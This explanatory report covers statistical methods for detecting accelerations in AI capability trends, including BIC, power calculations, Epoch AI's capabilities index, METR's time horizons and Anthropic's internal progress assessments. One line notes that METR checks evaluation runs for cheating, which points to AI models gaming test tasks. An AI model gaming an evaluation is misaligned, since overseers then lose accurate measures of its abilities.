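Many analysts choose between one line and two with the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which rewards a close fit and charges for every estimated quantity:

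BIC = n × ln(SSR/n) + (number of estimated quantities) × ln(n)

An evaluator using BIC chooses the model with the lowest value. For the twelve scores, one line has two coefficients and a BIC of 31.3. The best pair of free lines has an SSR of 44.6 and five estimated quantities (four coefficients and the break date), which makes its BIC 28.2. The evaluator would therefore announce a break that the search test can't confirm.

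The two methods disagree because BIC has no fixed false-alarm rate. With twelve readings, BIC's penalty for the three extra quantities is 3 × ln(12), or 7.5, and two lines can overcome it with an F of only 3.4. Noise produces an F at least that large one time in twelve at a single fixed date, and more often in a search over seven dates. The penalty grows with the length of the series, so BIC becomes stricter as data accumulate.

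Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses BIC to decide whether its piecewise line should have a break. It then compares that line with seven other curves, including a quadratic and an exponential, by how well each predicts scores up to six months beyond the data used to fit it. This helps avoid choosing a break that only fits noise in past scores, but the evaluator has to wait for the later scores.

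### The scaling law

To estimate how long an evaluator must wait to see a steeper trend, suppose the old line and the date of the break are known exactly. After the break, subtracting the old line from the scores leaves noise plus a line with slope Δ, the increase in slope. If *r* models arrive each year, the evaluator has *rT* scores *T* years after the break.

The uncertainty of a fitted slope depends on how far the readings are spread out in time. Its squared standard error is σ² divided by the sum of squared distances from the middle of the period, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For evenly spaced readings the average squared distance is T²/12, so the sum is rT³/12. If the line has to start from the old trend at the break, the evaluator measures distances from the break instead. The average is then T²/3 and the sum rT³/3. In both cases

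squared standard error = c × σ² / (r × T³)

with *c* equal to 12 for a free line and 3 for a joined one.

The evaluator raises the alarm when the estimated increase exceeds a certain number of standard errors. A one-sided error rate of 5% requires 1.645. To pass that limit 80% of the time, the true increase must be another 0.842 standard errors higher, which makes *z* = 2.49 in total. Setting Δ equal to *z* standard errors and solving for the time gives

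T = (c × σ² × z² / (r × Δ²))^(1/3)

*Factors affecting the detection of trends* (Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues, 1998) applies the same law to monthly atmospheric measurements, for which *r* and *c* are both 12 and cancel out. With the paper's stricter *z* of 3.3, a trend of 0.5% a year in a series with 10% monthly noise takes 16.3 years to detect.

Now suppose an index rises 15 points a year, with six releases a year and noise of σ = 2.5 points, which equals two months of normal progress.

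| Acceleration factor | Δ (points a year) | Free line | Joined line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 4.5 | 1.56 years (9.4 readings) | 0.98 years (5.9 readings) |
| 1.5 | 7.5 | 1.11 years (6.7 readings) | 0.70 years (4.2 readings) |
| 2 | 15 | 0.70 years (4.2 readings) | 0.44 years (2.6 readings) |
| 5 | 60 | 0.28 years (1.7 readings) | 0.18 years (1.1 readings) |

If the trend's slope doubles, the change becomes visible after about eight months when the new line is fitted separately, and after about five when it has to join the old line. If the slope increases by a factor of only 1.3, it takes about nineteen months with a separate line and about twelve with a joined one.

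The shortest times in the table are unreliable. Nobody can fit a free line to 1.7 readings, so in practice a fivefold acceleration would be detected when the next two or three models appear. Even for a doubling, the smooth formula doesn't account for the gaps between releases. With whole numbers of readings, a free line has 72% power at four readings and 94% at five, and the fifth arrives ten months after the break. A joined line has 72% power at two readings and 98% at three, and the third arrives six months after the break.

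These figures also assume that the evaluator knows σ and that the errors are normally distributed. If the evaluator has to estimate σ from the same five readings, the limit rises from 1.645 to 2.35 standard errors and the power drops from 94% to 77%. With only three or four readings, one freak score can decide the result because there are too few others to average it out.

The 5% error rate applies to a single test on a date fixed in advance. An evaluator who repeats the test after every release has several chances a year to mistake noise for a steeper trend, and so needs a higher limit, as a CUSUM does.

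### Simulated accelerations and a two-model rule

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tested detection on artificial data. They generated capability scores with a known acceleration, converted them into benchmark results, and tried to recover the acceleration by fitting a piecewise line with one break, whose date they estimated. They counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the new slope to the old exceeded a threshold. With moderate noise, they detected a doubling of the slope within two to three months when all models accelerated.

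That is much faster than in the worked example, mainly because the simulations had 40 to 120 models a year. In one of their settings, the noise is 0.05 units and there are 60 models a year. If capability grows 0.55 units a year, the rate they found in real data, the scaling law gives 1.6 months for a joined line and 2.6 for a free one. With six models a year, the times would be 3.5 and 5.6 months. The faster detection also came with many false alarms. In series with no acceleration, the method reported one 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in some settings. Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc and recommend it only for flagging cases to investigate further.

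The simulation results agree with the law on noise. Raising the noise eightfold made detection take 4.1 times as long, close to the predicted 4 times (8 to the power 2/3). But the size of the acceleration mattered less than the law predicts. A quadrupling should take about half as long to detect as a doubling, but in the simulations it was only slightly faster. The detection rule may explain this. It uses the ratio of the slopes without accounting for the uncertainty in that ratio, so noise may have set off some of the early alarms.

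*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler rule that needs no fitted line after the break. The rule divides the difference between two models' scores by the time between their releases, which must be at least three months. A company crosses the threshold if the result is five times its earlier trend. The factor of five comes from OpenAI's framework, which refers to a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

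With releases every two months, the closest pair that qualifies is four months apart. In the worked example, the slope between two such models has a standard error of 10.6 points a year, or 0.7 times the normal rate. Noise would almost never make normal progress look five times as fast. A true fivefold acceleration would pass the test only half the time at the first full comparison, because its expected result lies exactly on the threshold. Lowering the threshold to twice the normal rate would cause false alarms in 8% of comparisons, or about once every two years. Fitting a line helps only a little with so few models, since a line through five readings has a variance only a fifth lower than the slope between the first and last over the same period.

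Anterola and colleagues also show that doubling the pace of progress for a year and quintupling it for three months each add twelve months' worth of progress beyond the old trend. The short burst is harder to detect because the evidence for a steeper slope, measured in standard errors, grows with Δ × T^(3/2). At the same release rate, the burst provides half as much evidence as the year-long doubling.

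### What shortens or lengthens the wait

| Change to the worked example | Doubling, free | Doubling, joined | Factor 1.3, free | Factor 1.3, joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 years | 0.44 years | 1.56 years | 0.98 years |
| Half the noise | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Twice as many releases | 0.56 | 0.35 | 1.24 | 0.78 |
| Unknown break date | 0.88 | 0.56 | 1.97 | 1.24 |
| Correlation of one half between successive errors | 1.01 | 0.64 | 2.25 | 1.42 |
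| Old line estimated from two years of data | 0.71 | 0.57 | 1.94 | 1.94 |

Halving the noise shortens the wait by 37%, as much as quadrupling the number of releases would. Outside evaluators can't make a company release more models, but they can reduce the noise by running more benchmarks and repeating their tests. More testing doesn't remove all the noise, though. If a model is unusually strong at the kind of task that the benchmarks overrepresent, every repetition will contain the same error.

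Not knowing when the acceleration began lengthens the wait by about a quarter. For a one-sided test of one coefficient, the Andrews limits raise the requirement from 1.645 to about 2.67 standard errors, so *z* rises from 2.49 to 3.51. The cube root makes the wait grow proportionally less than *z*, since slightly more time brings much more evidence.

Correlated errors lengthen the wait more. If each error has a correlation φ with the next, Weatherhead and colleagues found that the wait grows by a factor of [(1 + φ)/(1 − φ)]^(1/3), or 1.44 when φ is one half. Successive models from one company may have correlated errors because they share training data and methods. More frequent releases then help little. If the correlation is one half between errors two months apart and decays exponentially with time, it is 0.71 between errors one month apart, so doubling the release rate from one every two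 months to one a month would shorten the wait by only 1%.

Correlation is also hard to measure. For ozone readings from Tateno in Japan, Weatherhead and colleagues estimated a detection time of about 14 years. With only two years of monthly data (24 readings) to estimate the correlation, the 95% interval for that time would run from 9 to 20 years. An AI company with six releases a year would need four years to collect that many readings. Other kinds of persistence require different corrections. *Effect of persistence on trend detection via regression* (Matalas and Sankarasubramanian, 2003) derives the increase in variance for several of them, including errors whose influence fades very slowly.

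The last row of the table drops the assumption that the old line is known exactly. With *T₀* years of earlier data, the squared standard error becomes

free: (12σ²/r) × (1/T³ + 1/T₀³)

joined: (3σ²/r) × (1/T + 1/T₀)³

When *T* equals *T₀*, the two expressions are the same, so assuming that the lines meet does not speed up detection. This is why both versions take 1.94 years for a factor of 1.3. Under these formulas, if an acceleration would take 1.56 years to detect with a perfectly known baseline, an evaluator with less than 1.56 years of earlier data will never reach 80% power, however long the new trend continues. Epoch AI had a mild form of this problem with one coding index, which had only about a year of data from before reasoning models arrived, and warned that its power to detect a break was limited.

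The baseline must also stay fixed. Anterola and colleagues point out that if an evaluator keeps updating it with recent models, a steady acceleration will raise the baseline too, and a break may never appear.

These difficulties usually occur together. With an unknown date, a correlation of one half and a two-year baseline, a doubling takes about sixteen or seventeen months to detect, whether or not the lines must meet. An acceleration by a factor of 1.3 takes nearly seventeen years to detect if the lines must meet, and if they need not, the evaluator never reaches 80% power. These figures are rough because they apply large-sample corrections to small samples, but a two-year baseline is clearly too short for detecting mild accelerations.

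### Why the first significant estimate is too high

Suppose the evaluator tests for an acceleration 0.70 years after the break, with a free line and a known baseline. The estimated slope has a standard error of 6.0 points a year, so it must exceed the old slope by at least 9.9 points a year to be significant. The smallest acceleration factor the evaluator can report as significant is therefore 1.66. If the true factor is 1.3, any significant estimate will be too high.

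Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call the average size of this error the exaggeration ratio, defined as the expected size of a significant estimate divided by the true effect. For a two-sided test with 80% power, the ratio is only 1.12, but it rises steeply once power falls below 50%. The next table applies their idea to the one-sided test at 0.70 years.

| True acceleration factor | Probability of an alarm | Average estimate when the alarm sounds |
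|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 5% | 1.83 |
| 1.3 | 18% | 1.88 |
| 1.5 | 34% | 1.93 |
| 2 | 80% | 2.14 |

When the slope truly increases by a factor of 1.3 and the alarm is triggered, the average estimate is 1.88, which exaggerates the increase almost threefold. When pure noise triggers the alarm, the average estimate is nearly the same. The size of the estimate is therefore little help in distinguishing the two cases, and a company whose safety policy refers to a doubling could easily mistake a mild acceleration for one close to its threshold. Waiting reduces the problem. After 1.56 years, the test has 80% power to detect a true factor of 1.3, and the average significant estimate is 1.34.

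The calculation requires an assumption about the true effect, which must come from outside the data. Gelman and Carlin recommended doing it both before and after a study. Lakens (2025) criticizes relying on it, and quotes Gelman as seeing mainly "rhetorical value" in such calculations and not using the method in practice. An evaluator can avoid part of the difficulty by reporting a confidence interval. At 0.70 years, an estimated factor of 1.8 has a 90% interval from about 1.1 to 2.5, so the data fit a slight acceleration about as well as they fit an acceleration by a factor of 2.5.

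## What public benchmark trends have shown, and how late

The clearest acceleration in the public record began around April 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that the best score on its capabilities index (ECI) rose by about 8 points a year before that month and by about 15 afterwards. The analysis includes a model from 17 December 2025, so it was published at least twenty months after the acceleration began. The delay can't have been much longer, because *METR Time Horizons* cited the result soon after METR revised its own figures in January 2026.

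### How Epoch AI found the break

A single benchmark is a poor record of long trends. As Ho and colleagues point out, it can only tell models apart while they are neither too bad nor too good for it, and models now pass through that middle range quickly. The ECI gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*, and fits them all together so that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

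Epoch AI fixes the capability scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 on this scale and a steepness of 0.2. Models with capabilities of 130, 140 and 150 should score 12%, 50% and 88%. Models at 160 and 170 should score 98.2% and 99.8%, which are too close to tell the two models apart, but a harder benchmark could separate them. Two models that were never run on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models were run on both of their benchmarks.

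To look for a break in the trend, Epoch AI scored 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record. For each of 5,000 candidate dates, it then fitted two lines that meet at that date. In the best fit, the lines meet on 8 April 2024 and the slope rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, an acceleration factor of 1.85. The 90% interval is 1.3 to 3.1 for the factor and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

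The bent line has a BIC of 47.0, compared with 50.4 for a straight one. Epoch AI converts the difference into a Bayes factor of 5.7, meaning the scores are 5.7 times as probable with a bend as without. An evaluator who had given a bend a 20% chance beforehand would now give it 59%. When Epoch AI resampled the records 2,000 times, the bent line had the better BIC in about 80% of the samples.

The slope before the break is estimated from only six of the 17 records, and four of those came within fourteen weeks in the winter of 2021–22. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are the only records in the two years that followed. Epoch AI relaxed its usual data requirements to include the earliest models and advises caution with their scores. It says the conclusions don't change substantially without those models.

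Epoch AI's scores also show how the evidence built up. The table compares a straight line with one that bends in April 2024, using only the records available at each date.

| Latest record | Records after the break | F for the bend | Estimated acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| o3, April 2025 | 7 | 5.1 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 9 | 8.6 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 11 | 10.1 | 1.9 |

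An evaluator who knew the date of the break in advance would need an F statistic of about 5 to detect it, and the data reached that level in April 2025, a year after the break. An evaluator who had to search for the date would need about 8.7, by Andrews's critical values. The F statistic falls just short of that when GPT-5 is added and passes it with Gemini 3 Pro, nineteen months after the break. Epoch AI therefore published with very little delay. Nearly all of the lag came from waiting for enough records, which scatter around the bent line by about 3.2 points, or almost five months of progress at the old rate.

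The replay makes the evaluator's task easier than it would have been in real time. It uses scores that Epoch AI calculated at the end of 2025, partly from benchmarks that may not have existed earlier, and a break date chosen with hindsight. The early estimates also shrink from 2.4 to 1.9 as records accumulate.

### Four metrics and eight curves

Epoch AI returned to the question in April 2026 with a broader study. It fitted eight curves to each of four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

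| Curve | Formula or rule | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | A jump and a new slope |
| Piecewise linear | One line or two, chosen by BIC | A sudden break, if any |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very mild acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
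| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Growth that compounds |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite capability at a finite date |

Because the time horizon is already a logarithm, an exponential curve there means double-exponential growth in the length of tasks.

Epoch AI prepared each data set in four ways, to check that the answer didn't depend on the choice of models. The first kept only models that set a record on release. The second kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. The third assigned each day the best score available by then, and the fourth drew straight lines between successive records.

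To test how well the curves predicted the ECI, Epoch AI fitted each one to the data up to June 2024 and measured its errors on later scores. It then added the later observations one at a time, repeating the process after each. It measured errors on the next point and over 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, and had chosen the six-month error as the main test beforehand. To check whether the result depended on a few observations, Epoch AI repeated the comparison leaving out each model in turn, or each tenth of the daily series. It counted a curve among the best if it beat the best curve overall in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch AI calls this check an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

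Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration, and separating reasoning models from other models predicted those three best. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering, had jumped ahead of other models and improved two to three times as fast. But Epoch AI cautions that companies also began to use more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning within the same few months, so the label "reasoning model" covers several changes.

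WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, a setting that companies have not trained for, so the pace of progress there may have stayed the same. But WeirdML V2 has only a one-year baseline and could easily have missed a moderate change. The three metrics that did accelerate rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well.

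The reasoning split also makes the estimated date harder to explain. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, after the entire 90% interval for the ECI break. The fit may place the break too early because it requires the two lines to meet. If scores jump by *J* points and the slope also rises by Δ, the new line, extended backwards, meets the old one J/Δ years before the jump. With the ECI's slope increase of 7.1 points a year, a jump of three points in mid-September would put the bend five months earlier, in April. In that case the real change came in September, recognition took about fifteen months, and the spring of 2024 is the wrong period to search for the cause.

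### Why several curves fit equally well

On each metric, several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the best-predicting curve, and Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. The 17 ECI records from the earlier analysis show why, since a quadratic fitted to them has a BIC of 48.6, between those of the straight and bent lines.

| Curve | BIC | November 2025 | May 2026 | January 2028 |
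|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 50.4 | 150.9 | 156.3 | 173.9 |
| Bent line | 47.0 | 154.3 | 162.0 | 187.1 |
| Quadratic | 48.6 | 153.9 | 162.4 | 194.5 |

Six months beyond the data, the bent line and the quadratic differ by 0.4 points, an eighth of the usual scatter. Epoch AI's main test uses this six-month horizon, at which no reasonable number of new models could show which curve fits better. By January 2028 the two differ by more than seven points, or about half a year of progress at the faster rate, and a hyperbolic curve could predict almost any value.

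The choice of curve also changes what an early warning should detect. On the bent line, the pace increased once, in 2024, and has been constant since. On the quadratic, the pace rises steadily throughout, reaching about 16 points a year in November 2025 and 22 in January 2028. If the quadratic is right, an evaluator who assumes the bent line would eventually raise an alarm even though the pace was still rising at the same rate as before. The records so far can rule out a pace that was constant throughout with fair confidence, but they can't settle which of the two curves is right.

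### METR's time horizon, from hint to confirmation

METR's time horizon measurements gave an earlier hint of the same change. The original report, in March 2025, put the doubling time at seven months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the report also noted that the doubling time since 2024 might be closer to three to five months, but this was based on only six data points. By August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) calculated doubling times of 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. It concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than before, but not much.

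METR (2026) confirmed the acceleration in January 2026, ten months after the hint, when it published a revised set of tasks and reported that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Epoch AI's earlier analysis dates the change in time horizons to October 2024. If that date is right, the hint came about five months after the change and the confirmation about fifteen.

Part of the apparent acceleration came from the revision itself. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53 others. The time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 had been 109 days, 1.8 times as fast as the long-run figure of 196 days. With the new tasks, the factor was 2.2, although the two sets of models largely overlap. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from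 a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Epoch AI had found an acceleration of only 40% when it fitted a break in the trend to the older time horizons.

Errors in the human completion times matter less for the trend. METR's original analysis took the length of a task to be the average time of the people who succeeded at it, and treated that length as exact. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed attempts, small samples and guesswork, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons are much less certain, because a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. Only an error that grows with task length would bend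 the line. ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible source of such an error, which is that METR's harder tasks went to stronger people.

The choice of success rate can matter more. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the 80% horizon, calculated from the same runs, looked flat after GPT-4, rose steeply as companies scaled up reinforcement learning, and returned to its earlier slope after o3. Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to leap ahead on the 50% chart but lay on the line through o3 and GPT-5.2 on the 80% chart. One commenter reported that some METR staff suspected noise in the recent 50% estimates. An evaluator using the 80% chart in February 2026 might have reported that an acceleration had just ended.

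### How saturation removes precision

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the time horizon of Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The next table compares that interval with METR's January estimates for earlier models. The last column converts each interval's width into months of progress, assuming one doubling every 89 days.

| Model | Time horizon | Interval | Width in months of progress |
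|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 6.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 5.1 |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes | 4.2 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | 6.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 10.6 |

The estimate was most precise for o3, which was in the middle of the test's range, and less than a year later estimates for new models were far less precise. A task gives the most information about a model that passes it about half the time. If the chance of success is *p*, the information is proportional to p × (1 − p), so a task that a model passes 95% of the time gives about a fifth as much information as one it passes 50% of the time. The set used for the Opus 4.6 estimate had 19 tasks that should take a person more than eight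 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Its successes were enough to exclude a low horizon, but it had too few failures to exclude a very high one, so the interval extends much further above the estimate than below it.

Another weakness is that METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in its January set that were eight hours or longer, and had estimated the rest.

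A real acceleration makes this worse, because it uses up the test sooner. Suppose a set of tasks has room for four more doublings. At 89 days per doubling, it lasts almost a year. If the pace doubles, the set lasts under six months, but detecting the change with the free line from the earlier worked example takes more than eight. If the pace quintuples, the set lasts ten weeks, and detection takes about fifteen. Once the tasks run out, scores level off near 100%, so a sharp acceleration can look like a slowdown on the chart.

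METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. At the recent rate, time horizons grow from 12 hours to 16 in only 37 days. A new measurement usually takes at least one to two weeks, because METR runs each task six times, about 1,000 runs in all, checks the runs for cheating and repeats those that break. It skips some models, and at one point Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 all lacked estimates. The series stopped with Claude Mythos in May 2026, so the best-known public measure of AI progress had no new points for six months.

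METR resumed it on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presented new evaluations of public models, including much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relaying reporting by The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. That is somewhat slower than January's 89 days, so the public trend shows no sign of a second acceleration. But a change of tasks in January moved the doubling time by twenty days, and a comparison across the November change is no more reliable.

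METR also tried tasks that depend on judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these may be closer to the part of research that AI has yet to take over, and they leave today's models plenty of room to improve. But the evaluation-design task, unlike a saturated test, is too hard to track progress. If every model scores zero, the results can't show how quickly the models are approaching success.

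### Records, release dates and unequal units

Charts of the frontier usually show only models that set a record, and records partly reflect luck. Suppose scores have a random error of 2.5 points. On average, the higher score of two equally capable models will be 1.4 points above their true level, and the highest of ten will be 3.8 points above it. If the number of companies with a leading model grew from two to ten in a year, the record would rise by an extra 2.4 points without any model being more capable. Over a short period, this level shift looks like a steeper slope. A lucky record can also hide progress for a while, because later models have to beat it to appear on the chart. Epoch AI's second way of preparing the data keeps all the main releases, which avoids most of this problem but requires a judgment about which releases are "main".

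Release dates cause a different error. If an evaluator carries the best score forward until a better one appears, the chart lags by half a year on average with yearly releases and by half a month with monthly ones. A company that switched from yearly to monthly releases would seem to gain more than five months of progress, even if its research continued at the same pace. Epoch AI's fourth method, drawing lines between records, removes this effect, but it is less useful for an early warning because the line after the latest record can't be drawn until the next record arrives. None of the four methods can include unreleased models, such as those METR examined inside Anthropic.

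Comparing slopes also assumes that a unit means the same thing everywhere on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's public data, which cover 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's standard method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. When they estimated the relation from the data instead, they found it close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 3-minute one. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

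Leading models crossed the flat stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and the autumn of 2024, when small gains in ability would have produced large gains in time horizon. Measured by ability, progress in those months would look slower than on METR's chart, and the rise that followed would look steeper. Nguyen and Fithian's finding concerns how much ability each doubling of the horizon represents, which matters when an evaluator wants to say by what factor progress has sped up. They do not dispute that the horizons grew exponentially.

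The ECI has no outside unit such as human time, so its spacing depends on the formula that links scores to capability. The formula puts models in the right order if the benchmarks do, but the ten points from 120 to 130 may not have taken as much research as the ten from 140 to 150. Stretching the upper part of the scale by a fifth would make a constant pace look like an acceleration by a factor of 1.2, and compressing it by a fifth would reduce Epoch AI's factor from 1.85 to about 1.5. A doubling in the ECI's slope is good evidence that something changed, but a policy that requires a doubling of the pace of progress needs to specify the scale.

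## What monitoring inside AI companies has found

AI companies can look for an acceleration in data that outsiders don't have, such as scores on private benchmarks and results for models they will release months later or not at all. Anthropic provides the best test so far of how much such data helps. Between February and November 2026, it published several assessments of its own pace of progress. METR then examined much of the same data and concluded that progress had sped up in October 2025.

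Anthropic's main measure is AECI, which uses Epoch AI's formula but mostly internal benchmark results, so its scores can't be compared with those of Epoch's own index. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains how the company estimates the error in each score. The company refits the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. These ranges are probably too narrow. For a simple average, leaving out a random fifth of the benchmarks changes the result only half as much as drawing a new set of benchmarks would.

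### The leap of April 2026

Anthropic missed the acceleration in the first official assessment. In February 2026, four months after the date METR later gave for its start, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating R&D. METR agreed in May, but objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely.

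The first strong signal came on 7 April, when the system card for Claude Mythos Preview showed that the model scored far above Anthropic's earlier trend. The card reported a slope ratio, which is the slope of AECI after a chosen breakpoint divided by the slope before it. This ratio estimates the acceleration factor, but it depended heavily on where Anthropic put the breakpoint.

A simple calculation shows why. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump, gives its size in the title. Suppose that progress had been perfectly steady until February, and that the new model then packed eight months of progress into two. It would be six months ahead of the old trend. If an evaluator draws a line from the old trend at the breakpoint to the new model, the slope ratio is

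ratio = 1 + 6/T

where *T* is the number of months between the breakpoint and the new model.

| Breakpoint | Months before Mythos Preview | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 2 | 4.0 |
| December 2025 | 4 | 2.5 |
| October 2025 | 6 | 2.0 |
| April 2025 | 12 | 1.5 |

All four ratios measure the same jump by one model. Fitting the slope to several models after the breakpoint would make the ratios less extreme, but a single high score at the end of the series would still raise the slope most when the breakpoint is recent. Whether a policy with its limit at a doubling is triggered could therefore depend on where the breakpoint is placed, which can't be determined from the data.

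Ordinary causes could also explain the leap. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, leaked information put Mythos Preview in a new tier of models, larger than the Opus models. If Anthropic used more computing power on it than its trend would predict, progress might return to a slower pace with later models. The company might also have tuned its models more closely to its internal benchmarks, which would make AECI rise faster than an independent index.

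### Outlier, level shift or new slope

The next piece of evidence was against an acceleration. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line to eight earlier models and found a trend of 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was about one point above that line, which put it less than a month ahead of the trend. Mythos Preview now looked like a possible outlier, and an evaluator who had warned of an acceleration in April might well have withdrawn the warning.

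That would have been a mistake, because the two models probably belonged to different tiers. If a company starts making a larger tier of model alongside its usual one, a score for the smaller tier is weak evidence of whether the frontier has moved. Later models in Mythos Preview's tier did not fall back to the old trend line, so it was not an outlier.

| Model | AECI | 95% interval | Benchmarks |
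|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 159.5 | 156.3 to 165.5 | 97 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160.7 | 157.4 to 167.1 | 64 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 162.0 | 158.2 to 169.0 | 46 |

In September Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was above the old trend by about as much as other recent Mythos-class models were. It concluded that the leap was a one-time rise in the whole trend line (a level shift), after which progress continued at its earlier pace.

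The scores fit this reading, but they were too imprecise to rule out a lasting acceleration. Between 7 April and 1 September, the old pace would have added 5.5 points to the frontier, and twice that pace would have added 11. The 5.5-point difference is smaller than the distance from Mythos 5.1's score to the top of its interval. Some errors affect all the models equally, so they cancel out in comparisons, but the intervals are also too narrow.

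The baseline also made a change harder to see. Anthropic fitted its trend line to the frontier before Mythos Preview, so the line may include models from as late as the winter of 2025–26, which METR counts as part of the faster period. If those models raised the line's slope, a real acceleration would look smaller against it.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the company's models as of 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. The central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private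 figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than any error in these measurements. But the threshold in the company's policy is 2, so the public version presented an estimate with a wide margin of error as a clear negative.

Anthropic's recent models had already beaten the best human results on many of its automated AI research tasks, so it no longer ran those tests for Mythos 5.1. It had built a replacement called CoBench, in which a model receives a past snapshot of the company's code, logs and internal messages and must find the cause of a problem that Anthropic's engineers later solved. The company thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%.

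Models can still score higher on CoBench, but it doesn't rank recent ones in the expected order. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, though staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work. In an earlier run that isn't directly comparable, Mythos 5 scored below Mythos Preview. Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5.1 may have lost points because it tends to run shorter investigations. Evaluators can't yet rely on CoBench to detect a change of slope, because better models don't reliably score higher on it.

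The September system card found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI, but noted that the company's indicators lag, so a very recent change would be hard to detect. METR tested Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before its release and contributed a short assessment to the card. Mythos 5.1 did so well in a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget that METR saw signs of above-trend gains in some skills that matter for AI research. Mythos 5.1 remained below expert level on open-ended research and conceptual arguments, which require more judgement.

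Anthropic's published estimates then rose quickly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in late September, and that the card for a Haiku model put it at about 1.7.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

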